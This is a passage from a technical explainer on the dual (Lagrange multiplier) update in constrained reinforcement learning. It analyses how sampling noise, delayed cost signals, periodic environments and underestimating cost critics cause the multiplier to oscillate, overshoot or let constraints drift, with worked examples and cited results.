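| 0.01 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 275 | 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 52 | 10,400 |

Dividing the step size α by ten steadies the true cost about as much as multiplying the batch size N by ten, and this model settles in about half as many episodes with the smaller step. But the model leaves out the noise in the actor's gradient, which a larger batch would also reduce.

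Baelde shows for the same linear model that additive zero-mean noise changes how widely the loop fluctuates but not whether it is stable. This result does not cover noise that depends on the state of the loop, as real cost noise does, because a policy that rarely touches hazards also has less variable costs. Training curves can also make a stable loop look unstable. At α = 0.1, fresh noise keeps restarting the model's damped oscillations, so the curves show irregular waves that never die out.

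The fluctuations reduce average reward. Near the optimum, a deviation x lowers the Lagrangian by ax²/2. Because cost still averages d, the average drop in the Lagrangian is entirely a drop in reward, of about ασ²/(4N). At N = 20, this is 2 units of reward with α = 0.1 and 0.2 units with α = 0.01.

The actor's gradient also becomes noisier. Its cost part is λ times an estimated gradient, so the variance of that part grows with λ². If λ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, its mean square is 2, so the cost part has twice the variance it would have with λ fixed at 1. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accounts for this dependence on λ with a policy gradient variance bound that depends on the multipliers. In an extreme case, Roy and colleagues imposed an impossible constraint for 7.5 million steps. The multiplier kept growing, the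 critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed.

Baelde measured the loss of reward in a small SAC agent with one-step episodes. When the environment's cost varied periodically, λ oscillated and spent a quarter of the time at zero. The agent still met its constraint on average, but its return fell from 0.248 to 0.227. The oscillation came from the periodic cost rather than sampling noise, and part of the lost return was due to the changing environment. A variant whose critic received the phase of the cycle recovered about half of the lost return.

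### Choosing the dual step size

A small α suppresses noise but slows the response to a violation. Squaring the dual update and summing over K updates makes the trade-off explicit. For any fixed multiplier μ ≥ 0:

average of (μ − λ_k)(Ĵ_k − d) ≤ (μ − λ_0)²/(2αK) + (α/2) · average of (Ĵ_k − d)²

The left side is the average dual regret, that is, how much more penalty a constant μ would have applied than the loop did. The first term on the right is the regret from a slow start. The second increases with noise, because the mean square of the estimated excess includes σ²/N. If λ starts at 0, μ = 2, K = 1,000 and the estimated excess has a typical size of 9, as at N = 20, the bound is smallest at α ≈ 0.007. If less noise reduces the typical size to 3, the best α rises to about 0.02.

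*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that its primal-dual method works with any dual update whose regret grows more slowly than the number of updates, provided that each policy is a best response to the current λ. Mondal and Aggarwal's analysis in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) does not require best responses. It shows that a smaller dual step improves the bound on reward but worsens the bound on constraint violation, so an intermediate step size is best. Some convergence results leave out sampling noise. For example, *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) compares constrained multi-agent methods, and its main theorem replaces each sampled violation with its expected value, although the algorithm itself uses sampled violations.

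#### Slow in the proofs, fast in the code

Convergence proofs for constrained actor-critic methods usually make λ the slowest variable. Baelde traces this ordering to a 2005 algorithm by Vivek Borkar, in which the critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and λ slowest. The actor and critic can then settle as though λ were constant. The underlying theorem requires the ratio of the slower step size to the faster one to shrink to zero during training, whereas practical loops usually hold both constant. The theorem doesn't require any particular variable to be the slow one, and Borkar noted that the actor and λ could swap speeds.

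The three reference codebases appear to do the reverse. All three set the policy's learning rate to 0.0003 by default. The multiplier's rate is 0.05 in safety-starter-agents and 0.035 in OmniSafe and SafePO, or about 167 and 117 times the policy's. Baelde's practical reason is that a slow multiplier leaves the constraint violated for a long time. With a steady excess of 2 and plain gradient steps, raising λ from 0 to 2 takes about 29 updates at α = 0.035 and more than 3,000 at α = 0.0003.

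The raw ratios overstate the difference in speed. All three codebases change λ once per batch of episodes but take many policy gradient steps on the same batch, so Baelde treats 117 and 167 as upper bounds and argues that only the direction of the comparison is reliable. Even the direction is uncertain, because a loop that takes 200 policy steps per batch has a total policy step of 0.06, more than λ's 0.035. The two rates also have different units, since one changes network weights and the other changes a multiplier. Whether the loop oscillates also depends on a and c, which configuration files don't provide.

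Multiplier learning rates can only be compared if the update schedule is also known, as Roy and colleagues' settings show. On their smaller map, the rate is 0.03 and the multipliers change every 2,000 steps. On the larger map, the rate is 0.00005, 600 times smaller, but the multipliers change at every step. The nominal movement over 2,000 steps is therefore 0.03 on the smaller map and 0.1 on the larger one.

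Roy and colleagues also update the multipliers with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so noise mainly slows the multiplier down. Suppose the true excess is 2. Plain gradient steps would raise λ by an average of 2α per update, whether N is 20 or 400. With Adam, λ rises by an average of 0.22α at N = 20, where the typical size of the estimate is about 9.2, and by 0.71α at N = 400, where it is 2.8. Adam also shrinks the penalty created by the floor. In the earlier example, the bound falls from 0.7 to about 0.08. Baelde's experiment with the SAC agent used plain gradient steps for the actor and does not cover Adam.

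### Larger batches and running averages

The most reliable way to reduce the noise is to run more episodes per update, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Roy and colleagues explain that SAC, an off-policy learner, normally updates after every environment step, which would give the multiplier only one new sample each time. Freezing the agent until a full batch arrives loses much of SAC's sample efficiency. They also tried updating the multipliers very often from large sets of samples, many of them from older policies, and saw significant overshoot. As a compromise on the smaller map, they updated the agent every 200 steps and the multipliers every 2,000, using only the latest 2,000 transitions. This is direct evidence about the dual update, but it comes from preliminary experiments for which they give no figures.

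Small batches can work if the step size is also small. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), which constrains measures of tail risk, proves convergence with only one trajectory per update.

Averaging the cost signal over successive updates reduces its noise without requiring more episodes. If Ĵ_C is replaced by a running average that gives weight 0.1 to the newest batch and 0.9 to the previous average, the standard error at N = 20 falls from 8.9 to 2.1, about as low as a batch of 380 episodes would give. But λ already adds up every estimate, so each batch still contributes its full error to λ, spread over about ten updates instead of one. The running average also lags behind the policy by a mean of nine updates.

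In the two-variable model with α = 0.1, that lag means smoothing raises the standard deviation of the true cost from 2.1 to 2.9, and that of λ from 2.9 to 3.5. At α = 0.01 the lag does little harm, but smoothing doesn't help either. The same problem appeared in practice with Baelde's agent, where averaging the dual signal over ten steps cut the loop's damping ratio from 0.063 to 0.034. A moving window like RAFALE's also has this drawback, because each update adds information from only about two new episodes. Smoothing is more useful in PID controllers, where some terms respond directly to the latest estimate.

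### Control variates from the cost critic

A cost critic can reduce the noise in measured cost without passing on its bias. The method needs a control variate: a quantity h that correlates with episode cost and has a known mean. The adjusted cost of an episode is

adjusted cost = cost − β(h − mean of h)

The correction averages to zero, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed β. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) gives the coefficient that minimises the variance, β = Cov(cost, h)/Var(h). This coefficient multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between cost and h. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, as doubling N would, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it about as much as a fivefold increase in N.

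One candidate for h is the critic's prediction at the episode's first state. If a simulator can generate thousands of starting states with little compute, averaging the critic over them gives the mean of h without running more episodes. This removes the noise from the starting state, but sparse costs often depend on what happens later. To reduce some of that later noise, the loop can also add, at each step, the critic's value for the chosen action minus its average value under the policy's action distribution. That difference has mean zero under the current policy even if the critic is inaccurate. With a perfect undiscounted critic and a deterministic environment, the two corrections together remove all the noise.

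If the critic underestimates cost by 5 everywhere, the error cancels in both corrections and λ still responds to the true cost. A poor critic only removes less noise, because it correlates less with cost. The coefficient β should come from earlier batches, because fitting it to the batch it corrects introduces a small bias. This argument comes from the formula rather than from an experiment on a multiplier, but the method seems worth trying in any loop that already has a cost critic.

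### Sampling rare costly events

Some of the variation in cost comes from differences between starting conditions, and stratified sampling can remove it. Suppose 10% of layouts are crowded, with an average cost of 117, and the other 90% are open, with an average cost of 17. The overall mean is 27, and the difference between the two kinds of layout accounts for 900 of the total variance of 1,600. Running exactly two crowded and 18 open layouts in every batch of 20 eliminates that part, which reduces the variance of the batch average as much as raising N from 20 to about 46. The sampling has to match the known frequencies, or the loop has to reweight the results. Even with this reduction, the chance of a wrong-way update falls only from 41% to 37%.

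For very rare events, even large batches may contain no useful information. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the relative error of a probability p estimated from N samples as about 1/√(Np). If p = 0.001, reducing this error to 10% takes 100,000 episodes. A batch of 20 episodes has a 98% chance of containing no failures. If the limit is also 0.001 and the step size is α, λ falls by 0.001α after a batch with no failures and rises by 0.049α after a batch with one.

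Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the samples and weights each episode by its true probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. Suppose 10% of the altered episodes end in failure and each failure has weight 0.01. The estimate still averages 0.001, the true failure rate, but its variance per episode is about 110 times smaller than under ordinary sampling.

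Such weights are hard to control in long episodes because each weight is a product of one ratio per step. If the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, then after 1,000 independent steps the mean square weight is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, so 22,000 weighted episodes give roughly as much information as one unweighted episode. To address this, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) learn a sampling distribution that depends on the current state in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, and their method improved on several baselines in a control task. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) alters the environment's transition probabilities instead.

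Deliberately causing failures is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore designs a data-collecting policy that gives lower variance than on-policy sampling and keeps its own cost within a set bound.

These methods evaluate a fixed policy, and none of the results above comes from a dual update. During training, the sampling distribution would have to change with the policy. If the distribution gave too little probability to a new kind of failure, most batches would underestimate cost and λ would fall, until a rare episode with a very large importance weight drove λ up again. For now, importance sampling is easier to recommend for testing the final policy than for setting λ.

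### Variance-reduced primal-dual algorithms

Several algorithms use variance reduction throughout the loop. Theorists compare them by sample complexity, the number of environment steps needed to bring both the loss of reward and the constraint violation within ε. For general policy classes such as neural networks, Mondal and Aggarwal's method needs samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier result was 1/ε⁴. Halving the error now takes four times as many samples instead of sixteen, and no algorithm can improve on the exponent of 2. The bound also contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻⁷, which is 10¹⁴ at γ = 0.99, so it can't be used to estimate how many samples training needs in practice.

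The improvement comes entirely from how the algorithm updates the actor. For each policy update, it runs an inner loop of accelerated gradient steps to estimate the policy gradient and averages the second half of them. It then updates λ from a single trajectory. To estimate a discounted cost without bias, it stops that trajectory with probability 1 − γ at each step and adds up the undiscounted costs, so that it counts step t with probability γ^t.

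This estimate can be far noisier than an ordinary discounted sum. If every step costs exactly 1 and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 99.5, all of it from the random stopping time. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) also estimates values from randomly stopped trajectories. Mondal and Aggarwal reach the optimal exponent despite this noise, which suggests that noise in λ matters less in the long run than noise in the policy gradient, as long as the estimate is unbiased and the dual step is small enough.

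Their guarantee applies to an average over training. For the final policy, *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) proves a bound that can be as high as 1/ε⁴, depending on how well the policy class can represent good policies.

Variance in the critic may matter more than batch size or step size. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) identifies it as the main bottleneck in ordinary actor-critic training, where the actor's updates already have low variance. Adding a momentum-based correction and a buffer to the critic improves the sample complexity from 1/ε³ to 1/ε² and allows larger steps late in training. The result covers problems without constraints, so it doesn't test the effect on dual updates.

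Variance reduction does reach the dual signal in the work of Ying, Guo and Ding, in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction*. Their constraints depend on how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and Ying and colleagues apply recursive estimators both to those frequencies and to the policy gradient. For an ordinary expected cost, an estimator of this kind would be:

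Ĵ_k = C_k + (1 − w)(Ĵ_{k−1} − C′_k)

C_k is the average cost of the new batch, and C′_k is the same average reweighted to represent the previous policy. Because both come from the same episodes, much of their noise cancels when the two policies are similar. The estimator also corrects the old value for the change in policy, so it doesn't lag as a running average does. In the two-variable model with α = 0.1, N = 20 and w = 0.1, perfect correction would lower the standard deviation of the true cost from 2.1 to 1.7, whereas smoothing raised it to 2.9. The gain is modest because λ still accumulates the error of every batch.

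Ying and colleagues' numerical experiments support the method as a whole, and they come closest to testing the dual signal of all these results. The method's sample complexity is 1/ε⁴.

*Primal-Dual Stochastic Mirror Descent for MDPs* (Tiapkin and Gasnikov, 2022) avoids accumulating cost errors in a multiplier. At each step, its algorithm checks an approximate constraint value. If the value is acceptable, the algorithm improves the objective, and otherwise it reduces the violated constraint. It computes the multipliers afterwards from how often it worked on each constraint. If every approximate constraint value is within e_max of its true value, then after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², the final violation is at most ε + 2e_max with high probability.

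The proof covers convex problems, not neural network policies. It also requires a bound on every error, so its guarantee does not improve when the errors average to zero. With σ = 40 and N = 20, a bound that holds for 95% of batches is about 18, so the guarantee would allow a violation of 36 when the limit is 25. The ordinary dual update is much less sensitive to this noise because errors of opposite sign cancel in λ.

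## Delayed cost signals and overshoot

A delayed cost signal measures an earlier policy, so even an accurate measurement is higher than the current cost when cost is falling and lower when cost is rising. This error changes with the policy and weakens the loop's damping, whereas a constant bias only moves the point at which the loop settles. The delay also adds to the dual update's own lag, which *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats as part of the root cause of oscillation.

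### Sources of delay

The effect of delay depends on D, the mean age of the cost data, measured in dual updates. One source of delay is the wait for episodes to finish. PPO holds the policy fixed while it collects a batch, so D is close to zero. An off-policy learner that changes its policy at every step measures the cost of a mixture of policies. When a 1,000-step episode ends, its steps are on average 500 policy updates old. If λ changes once per episode, this age is half a dual update. If the learner instead changes λ at every step and reuses the latest episode's cost until the next one ends, D averages about 1,000.

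Replayed data can be much older. Roy and colleagues keep a replay buffer of a million transitions on their smaller map. When the buffer is full, a uniform sample is 500,000 steps old on average. They update the multiplier every 2,000 steps, so the sample is 250 dual updates old. This is why they take the multiplier's samples from the newest transitions.

Moving averages and critics also add lag. A plain average of the last ten signals trails the newest by 4.5 updates. A critic needs time to learn about a new policy, and SAC slows this learning further by computing the critic's training targets from a gradually changing copy of the critic. In Roy and colleagues' agent, that copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update, so it trails by about 200 critic updates.

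Asynchronous workers cause delay because the learner keeps updating while they run their episodes. With W workers and one dual update per finished episode, about W − 1 other episodes finish while each one runs, so 32 workers give a delay D of about 31 updates. This delay occurs in addition to the finishing-order bias that Shmueli and Shperberg bounded and the larger bias from discarding unfinished episodes.

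### How λ overshoots

In the worked example, x is the policy's deviation from the optimum and m is the multiplier's. Suppose the dual update uses the cost from D updates ago:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η(a·x_k + c·m_k)

m_{k+1} = m_k + α·c·x_{k−D}

The table compares D = 0 with D = 10 for η = 0.1, a = c = 1 and α = 0.1. Both runs start with λ one unit too low and cost one unit over the limit, and earlier costs were also one unit over. The optimal λ is large enough that the floor at zero has no effect.

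| Update | Cost minus limit, D = 0 | λ minus optimum, D = 0 | Cost minus limit, D = 10 | λ minus optimum, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 30 | −0.17 | 0.28 | −0.78 | 1.22 |
| 40 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.95 | 0.79 |
| 50 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| 60 | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.19 | −0.93 |
| 70 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.79 | −1.15 |
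| 80 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 | −0.66 |

With the delay, cost drops below the limit just before update 19, but the next ten signals come from earlier policies that were still over it. These signals add another 0.40 to λ, which peaks at update 29, 1.23 above its optimum. By then cost is already 0.73 below the limit. Cost reaches its lowest point, 0.97 below the limit, at update 38, and λ stays above its optimum until update 49.

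λ then overshoots in the other direction. Cost rises above the limit again just before update 58, but the cost signals still come from earlier policies that met the limit, so λ keeps falling for another ten updates. It reaches 1.17 below its optimum at update 68, and cost climbs to a second peak of 0.92 above the limit at update 77, compared with 0.04 without the delay. With the delay, each full cycle reduces the swing by about 10% instead of 96%, and cost takes more than 2,000 updates instead of 52 to settle within 0.05 of the limit.

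A training log can hide this delay if it plots the delayed cost signal. In the delayed example, λ lags the true cost by nearly 140°, compared with 90° in the oscillating run of Stooke and colleagues, yet λ still peaks exactly when the plotted cost crosses the limit. The extra lag shows up only when cost is measured on fresh episodes of the current policy.

Delay alone does not cause persistent violation. Once the policy stops changing, old costs equal the current one, so the resting point is the same as without delay. Even if the loop never settles, the sum of K delayed signals differs from the sum of K true costs only by the D values at each end. The summed-update bound therefore still implies that the long-run average cost is at most d, as long as λ stays bounded. But a run that stops at update 77 returns a policy whose cost is near the peak of its cycle.

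### How delay limits the step size

With the delay, the eigenvalues z of the loop solve:

z^D · (z − 1)(z − 1 + ηa) + ηαc² = 0

For D = 0 this is the quadratic equation of the original example. The loop is stable if every solution has magnitude below 1. At the largest stable α, a pair of solutions lies on the unit circle at z = e^{±iω}, and the loop cycles indefinitely with a period of 2π/ω. Substituting z = e^{iω} and comparing angles gives the first equation below, whose smallest positive solution is the ω needed. Comparing magnitudes then gives the limit on α:

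(D + ½)ω + angle(e^{iω} − 1 + ηa) = π/2

α_max = 2 sin(ω/2) · |e^{iω} − 1 + ηa| / (ηc²)

For D = 10, ω is 0.082, or a period of 76 updates, and α_max is about 0.10, down from 1 without delay. The run in the table used α = 0.1, so it was barely stable. The limit α_max is 0.51 for D = 1, 0.26 for D = 3 and 0.042 for D = 30.

If the delay is short compared with the period of the oscillation, a simpler formula shows where the damping goes. Deviations shrink at a rate per update of about:

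(η/2) · (a − (D + 1)αc²)

Setting this to zero gives α_max ≈ a/((D + 1)c²), or 0.09 for D = 10. For very long delays, the true limit is up to 1.57 times this value. The limit depends little on the policy's step size, so doubling the delay means roughly halving the dual step size.

The formula also accounts for the damping that Baelde's SAC agent lost because of its ten-step average. The damping ratio is the decay rate divided by the loop's natural frequency, c√(ηα). With the agent's measured gains and a mean lag of 4.5 updates, the formula gives a ratio of 0.035, close to Baelde's exact 0.034.

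### Frequent updates from old samples

Roy and colleagues saw overshoot when they updated their multipliers very often from large sets of partly old samples, which is consistent with this explanation. They report that this practice also kept the multipliers from stabilising.

Updating λ more often from overlapping sets of transitions makes the same data move λ further and increases the delay, measured in updates. Suppose a loop updates λ after every step from the latest 2,000 transitions, instead of once every 2,000 steps. Each transition then enters 2,000 updates instead of one, so with α unchanged, the same data move λ 2,000 times as far. The data are also about 1,000 updates old on average, instead of half an update. Either change alone could destabilise a loop that was stable before.

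Roy and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between the variance of the cost estimate, how closely its data match the current policy, and sample efficiency. An estimate from many old samples has low variance but lags behind the current policy. Using only a few new samples keeps the estimate current but makes it noisy, and collecting many new samples requires freezing the agent.

The settings for the larger map show that old data can still work if the learning rate is small enough. With an update at every step, the data are about 2,500 updates old on average, but the learning rate times D + 1 is only about 0.13. On the smaller map, where the delay is half an update, the same product is 0.045. Neither value can be compared directly with the stability limit, because Adam rescales the updates and the values of a and c are unknown.

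Theory for delayed constraint feedback exists mainly in online convex optimisation, where a learner chooses a point in each round and only later learns that round's convex loss and constraint functions. *Delay-Tolerant Constrained OCO with Application to Network Resource Allocation* (2021) described the effect of delays longer than one round as poorly understood. The best guarantee it cites for such delays lets total violation over T rounds grow as T^(3/4), and it proposes a method with a stronger bound. *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Time-varying Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (2022) proves a bound on total violation proportional to √((τ + 1)T) for a delay of τ rounds, provided that the algorithm's parameters are set to match the delay. The bound on average violation per round is then proportional to √((τ + 1)/T), so a delay of ten rounds requires 11 times as many rounds as no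 delay for the same guarantee. The result does not cover neural network policies.

### Resonance when the environment keeps changing

Sometimes only one of the two updates is out of date, as when the actor relies on a learned critic while measured cost drives λ. In a stationary task, the critic can catch up once the policy settles. If the environment changes periodically, the critic may never catch up, and Baelde showed in October 2026 that this mismatch can make the loop resonate. Baelde's motivating example is an agent that bids for advertising space and must spend a set budget each day.

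Baelde separates two kinds of periodic change. In the first, the level of cost rises and falls but its response to the policy stays the same, and λ oscillates by a bounded amount. If the changes are slow, λ follows its moving optimum whatever the step sizes. At the worst frequency, a fast multiplier overshoots. With α = 100η and a = c = 1, λ swung over a range of 22.3 when the slowly moving optimum covered a range of only 0.2.

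In the second kind, the sensitivity c changes. For example, the same bid buys a different number of ad views at 3 a.m. and at 9 p.m. Periodic changes in a system's coefficients can make its oscillations grow exponentially, and the effect is strongest when the changes occur at twice the system's natural frequency. Engineers call this parametric resonance.

#### Why a shared estimate prevents resonance

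Let c_actor be the sensitivity that the actor's critic has learned and c_dual the sensitivity of the cost signal that drives λ. Baelde measures the energy of the oscillation as E = αx² + ηm². If the two updates act continuously, E changes at the rate:

−2ηαa·x² + 2ηα(c_dual − c_actor)·x·m

The first term can only remove energy. The second vanishes when both updates use the same sensitivity, because one update then removes the energy that the other adds. The loop then stays stable as long as c never reaches zero, regardless of how fast c varies or the shape of its cycle. For discrete updates, Baelde's analysis also requires αc² to be below about 0.37a.

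If the two sensitivities differ, the second term can add energy in every cycle. Suppose they vary in phase, by fractions ε_actor and ε_dual of their mean. At twice the natural frequency, oscillations grow when

|ε_dual − ε_actor| > 4ζ

where ζ is the loop's damping ratio. With η = 0.001, α = 0.1 and a = c = 1, the threshold is 0.18. A dual signal whose sensitivity varies by 20% over the cycle therefore destabilises the loop if the critic has learned only the average. Raising α/η from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.018. If α = η, the threshold is close to 2, the largest mismatch possible, and resonance all but disappears. At OmniSafe's default step sizes and with c near 1, the resonant period is about 970 updates. That is 16 hours at one minute per update and almost a week at ten, so a daily cycle falls within the range.

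A lagging critic creates this mismatch even if it eventually learns the right values. Suppose the true sensitivity varies by a fraction ε at frequency ω, and the critic closes the gap to it with a time constant of τ updates. The effective mismatch is:

ε · ωτ / √(1 + (ωτ)²)

This ranges from nearly zero for a fast critic to ε for a very slow one. With the step sizes above and ε = 0.3, a time constant of 38 updates is enough to cross the threshold.

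These thresholds apply to a mismatch concentrated at one frequency. In Baelde's simulations, spreading the mismatch over a frequency band 32 times as wide as the loop's decay rate more than tripled the threshold, so irregular changes are less dangerous than a regular cycle.

#### Tests on a soft actor-critic agent

Baelde tested the theory on a small SAC agent with one-step episodes. Its action is a number θ between 0 and 1, its reward is θ − θ²/2, and its cost is θ times a sensitivity that varies sinusoidally around 1. With a cost limit of 0.3, the optimal λ is 0.7. The replay buffer spans many cycles and the agent does not observe the phase, so its critic learns the average sensitivity. But the cost signal for λ is averaged over only ten steps, so it follows the cycle. Baelde measured the loop's gains in runs without the cycle and used them to predict when λ would lock onto half the cycle's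 frequency, the sign of parametric resonance.

The predictions for the plain agent were correct. With a 40% variation at the predicted frequency, λ locked in all ten runs at α/η = 100 and in none of ten at α/η = 10. With an 80% variation, it locked in nine of ten runs at α/η = 10 and in none of 50 at α/η = 1. Giving the critic the phase of the cycle, so that both updates used the same sensitivity, prevented locking in all 75 runs.

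The phase-aware critic recovered only part of the lost reward because the varying sensitivity also shifts the cost level, and a shared estimate does not remove that oscillation.

Baelde expected λ to lock at the central frequency in at least six of ten runs when the agent's multiplier update included a proportional term, but it did not lock in any of them. The linear analysis ignores the floor at zero, which λ often reached. The floor suppressed the resonance in that agent, but in the plain agent it widened the range of frequencies at which λ locked. The floor also turns the exponential growth that the linear theory predicts into a steady cycle of limited size.

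The analysis reduces the policy to one parameter, which is exact only if the cost gradient lines up with a principal direction of the objective's curvature. It also does not cover several constraints that vary at different frequencies. The agent in the experiment solves a one-step problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about long episodes.

Baelde also notes a result that seems to contradict the theory. When Stooke and colleagues increased the integral gain, which plays the role of α, the cost oscillations shrank and eventually vanished. Baelde suggests that the larger gain may have moved the loop's natural frequency away from that of the disturbances caused by policy improvement, but has not tested this. Resonance seems a real risk for loops with a strong, regular cycle, but there is little evidence yet that it explains oscillation in ordinary benchmark tasks.

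### Remedies for delay

Shortening the measurement window is the fix with the fewest drawbacks. Cutting the window in Baelde's agent from ten steps to one would nearly double the damping ratio and add little noise to λ, because λ already sums the signals.

If the delay is unavoidable, α has to be smaller. In the worked example with D = 10, when α is lowered from 0.1 to 0.02, cost comes within 0.05 of the limit in about 85 updates and then dips less than 0.01 below it. At α = 0.01 there is no overshoot, but settling takes about 240 updates. In practice a and c are unknown, so a sensible rule is to keep α(D + 1) constant when the window, the number of workers or the update interval changes.

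Updating λ less often, but from fresh data, also works, though partly because it slows λ down. If λ changes once every ten policy updates, from a fresh measurement each time, the stability limit on α returns to 1. That is 0.1 per policy update, almost the same as the limit for updating λ every time from data that are ten updates old. In practice, the advantage is that each measurement is used only once and the safe step size no longer depends on the age of the data. Another option is to change the update rule by adding derivative terms or a disturbance observer, or by using the smoothed multiplier of Yu and colleagues, whose convergence theorem allows for delayed updates.

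If an environment has a regular cycle, the actor and the multiplier should respond to it in the same way. Updating λ from the critic's estimates achieves this, but any bias in the critic then shifts the enforced limit. Baelde's phase-aware agent avoids this problem by changing the critic and still updating λ from measured cost. If the cycle is known, adding the time of day to the critic's inputs is therefore the better first step. If it is unknown, the critic has to adapt within a small fraction of the cycle. In the example with η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the resonant period is 314 updates. For a cycle of that length, a critic with a time constant of five updates reduces the mismatch to about a tenth of the variation in sensitivity.

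## How cost critics become biased, and what the bias does

Delay makes a cost critic wrong only while the policy is changing. A critic can also be wrong in the same direction at every update, even after the policy has settled. Cost critics usually underestimate cost, because the actor update favours actions with low predicted cost, and many of those predictions are too low.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

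Suppose a critic's estimate for action a is Q(a) + ε(a), where Q(a) is the true expected future cost and ε(a) is an error with mean zero. Let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the lowest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for a*:

min over a of (Q(a) + ε(a)) ≤ Q(a*) + ε(a*)

Taking expectations removes the last term and leaves

E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q

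The lowest of the estimates is too low on average, even though each one is right on average. Wu and colleagues take this inequality from a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz on function approximation in reinforcement learning.

The gap grows with the number of actions and the spread of the errors. If all true costs are equal and the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the lowest estimate is on average 0.56σ too low with two actions, 1.03σ with four and 1.54σ with ten. An error that all actions share adds nothing to the gap, because it cannot change which estimate is lowest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gaps are half as large. Neural networks tend to make similar errors for similar actions, which keeps the bias finite even in continuous action spaces.

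When the critic drives the dual update, the relevant error is the gap between the estimate and the true cost of the action the policy chose. This gap can be larger than the inequality suggests. Suppose two actions differ in true cost by 2σ, and the policy picks the one with the lower estimate. That estimate averages only 0.05σ below the lower true cost. But in 8% of cases, errors lead the policy to pick the action with the higher true cost, so the estimate averages 0.21σ below the true cost of the chosen action.

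An actor in a constrained problem maximises reward minus λ times cost, so the size of λ determines how strongly it selects for low cost estimates. Suppose again that all actions are equally good, and that reward and cost errors are independent with standard deviations σ_r and σ_c. The estimated cost of the chosen action is then too low by an average of

M · λσ_c² / √(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²)

where M is the gap for the given number of actions, such as 1.54 for ten. With ten actions and both standard deviations equal to σ, the bias is zero at λ = 0, 0.69σ at λ = 0.5, 1.09σ at λ = 1 and 1.46σ at λ = 3. Wu and colleagues accordingly make their argument only for λ above zero. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, likewise expect the effect mainly while the policy is violating its constraint.

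The same selection occurs in most deep reinforcement learning agents, although they take small gradient steps instead of picking the lowest estimate from a list. Let g be the true gradient of cost with respect to the action, and e the zero-mean error in the critic's gradient. A step of size s against the estimated gradient lowers the estimated cost by s|g + e|² but the true cost by only s·g·(g + e). On average, the estimated cost falls by s·E|e|² more than the true cost. Further steps widen this gap until new data correct the critic.

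Gao and colleagues adapt a more general version of the argument from TD3, an off-policy algorithm. They compare two small policy updates from the same starting point. One follows the true cost Q and produces the policy π, and the other follows the critic's estimate Q̂ and produces π̂. For steps of equal length:

Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂)

The first and last inequalities hold because each update takes the steepest step down its own cost function. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π on average. An unbiased critic satisfies it, but a critic whose estimates start well above the true cost may not, so the argument does not rule out overestimation.

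### How bootstrapping compounds the error

Cost critics usually learn by bootstrapping. The training target for an action is the cost of the current step plus γ times the critic's own prediction for the next state and action. An underestimate in that prediction becomes part of the target for the current step.

If each such backup adds an underestimate of b, the total bias B satisfies B = b + γB, so B = b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per backup grows 100-fold to 1.0. If costs are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, an episode limit of 25 corresponds to 2.5 in the critic's discounted units, so an error of 1.0 is large. When λ is updated using this critic's estimates, the true discounted cost settles at 3.5 and the episode cost at 35.

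The bias builds up gradually. If each backup uses the latest critic, half of the eventual bias is present after 69 backups. With a target copy that moves 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update, reaching that point takes about 14,000 updates. An agent can therefore meet its cost limit early in training and exceed it later, even if its settings don't change.

The factor of 1/(1 − γ) is an upper limit. It is only about 39 when 50 steps remain in an episode, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. An agent that keeps choosing an underestimated action also keeps collecting data on its true cost, which can correct the critic. The policy avoids overestimated actions, so it collects little new data to correct them. Gao and colleagues note that this avoidance also makes overestimates spread less through bootstrapping.

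### Off-policy data, sparse costs and early training

The selection bias is proportional to σ, so a less accurate critic is also more biased. Wu and colleagues expect larger errors in off-policy training because older policies generated the data in the replay buffer, which may contain few of the actions that the current policy prefers. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) also names cost underestimation as a main reason why off-policy methods violate constraints.

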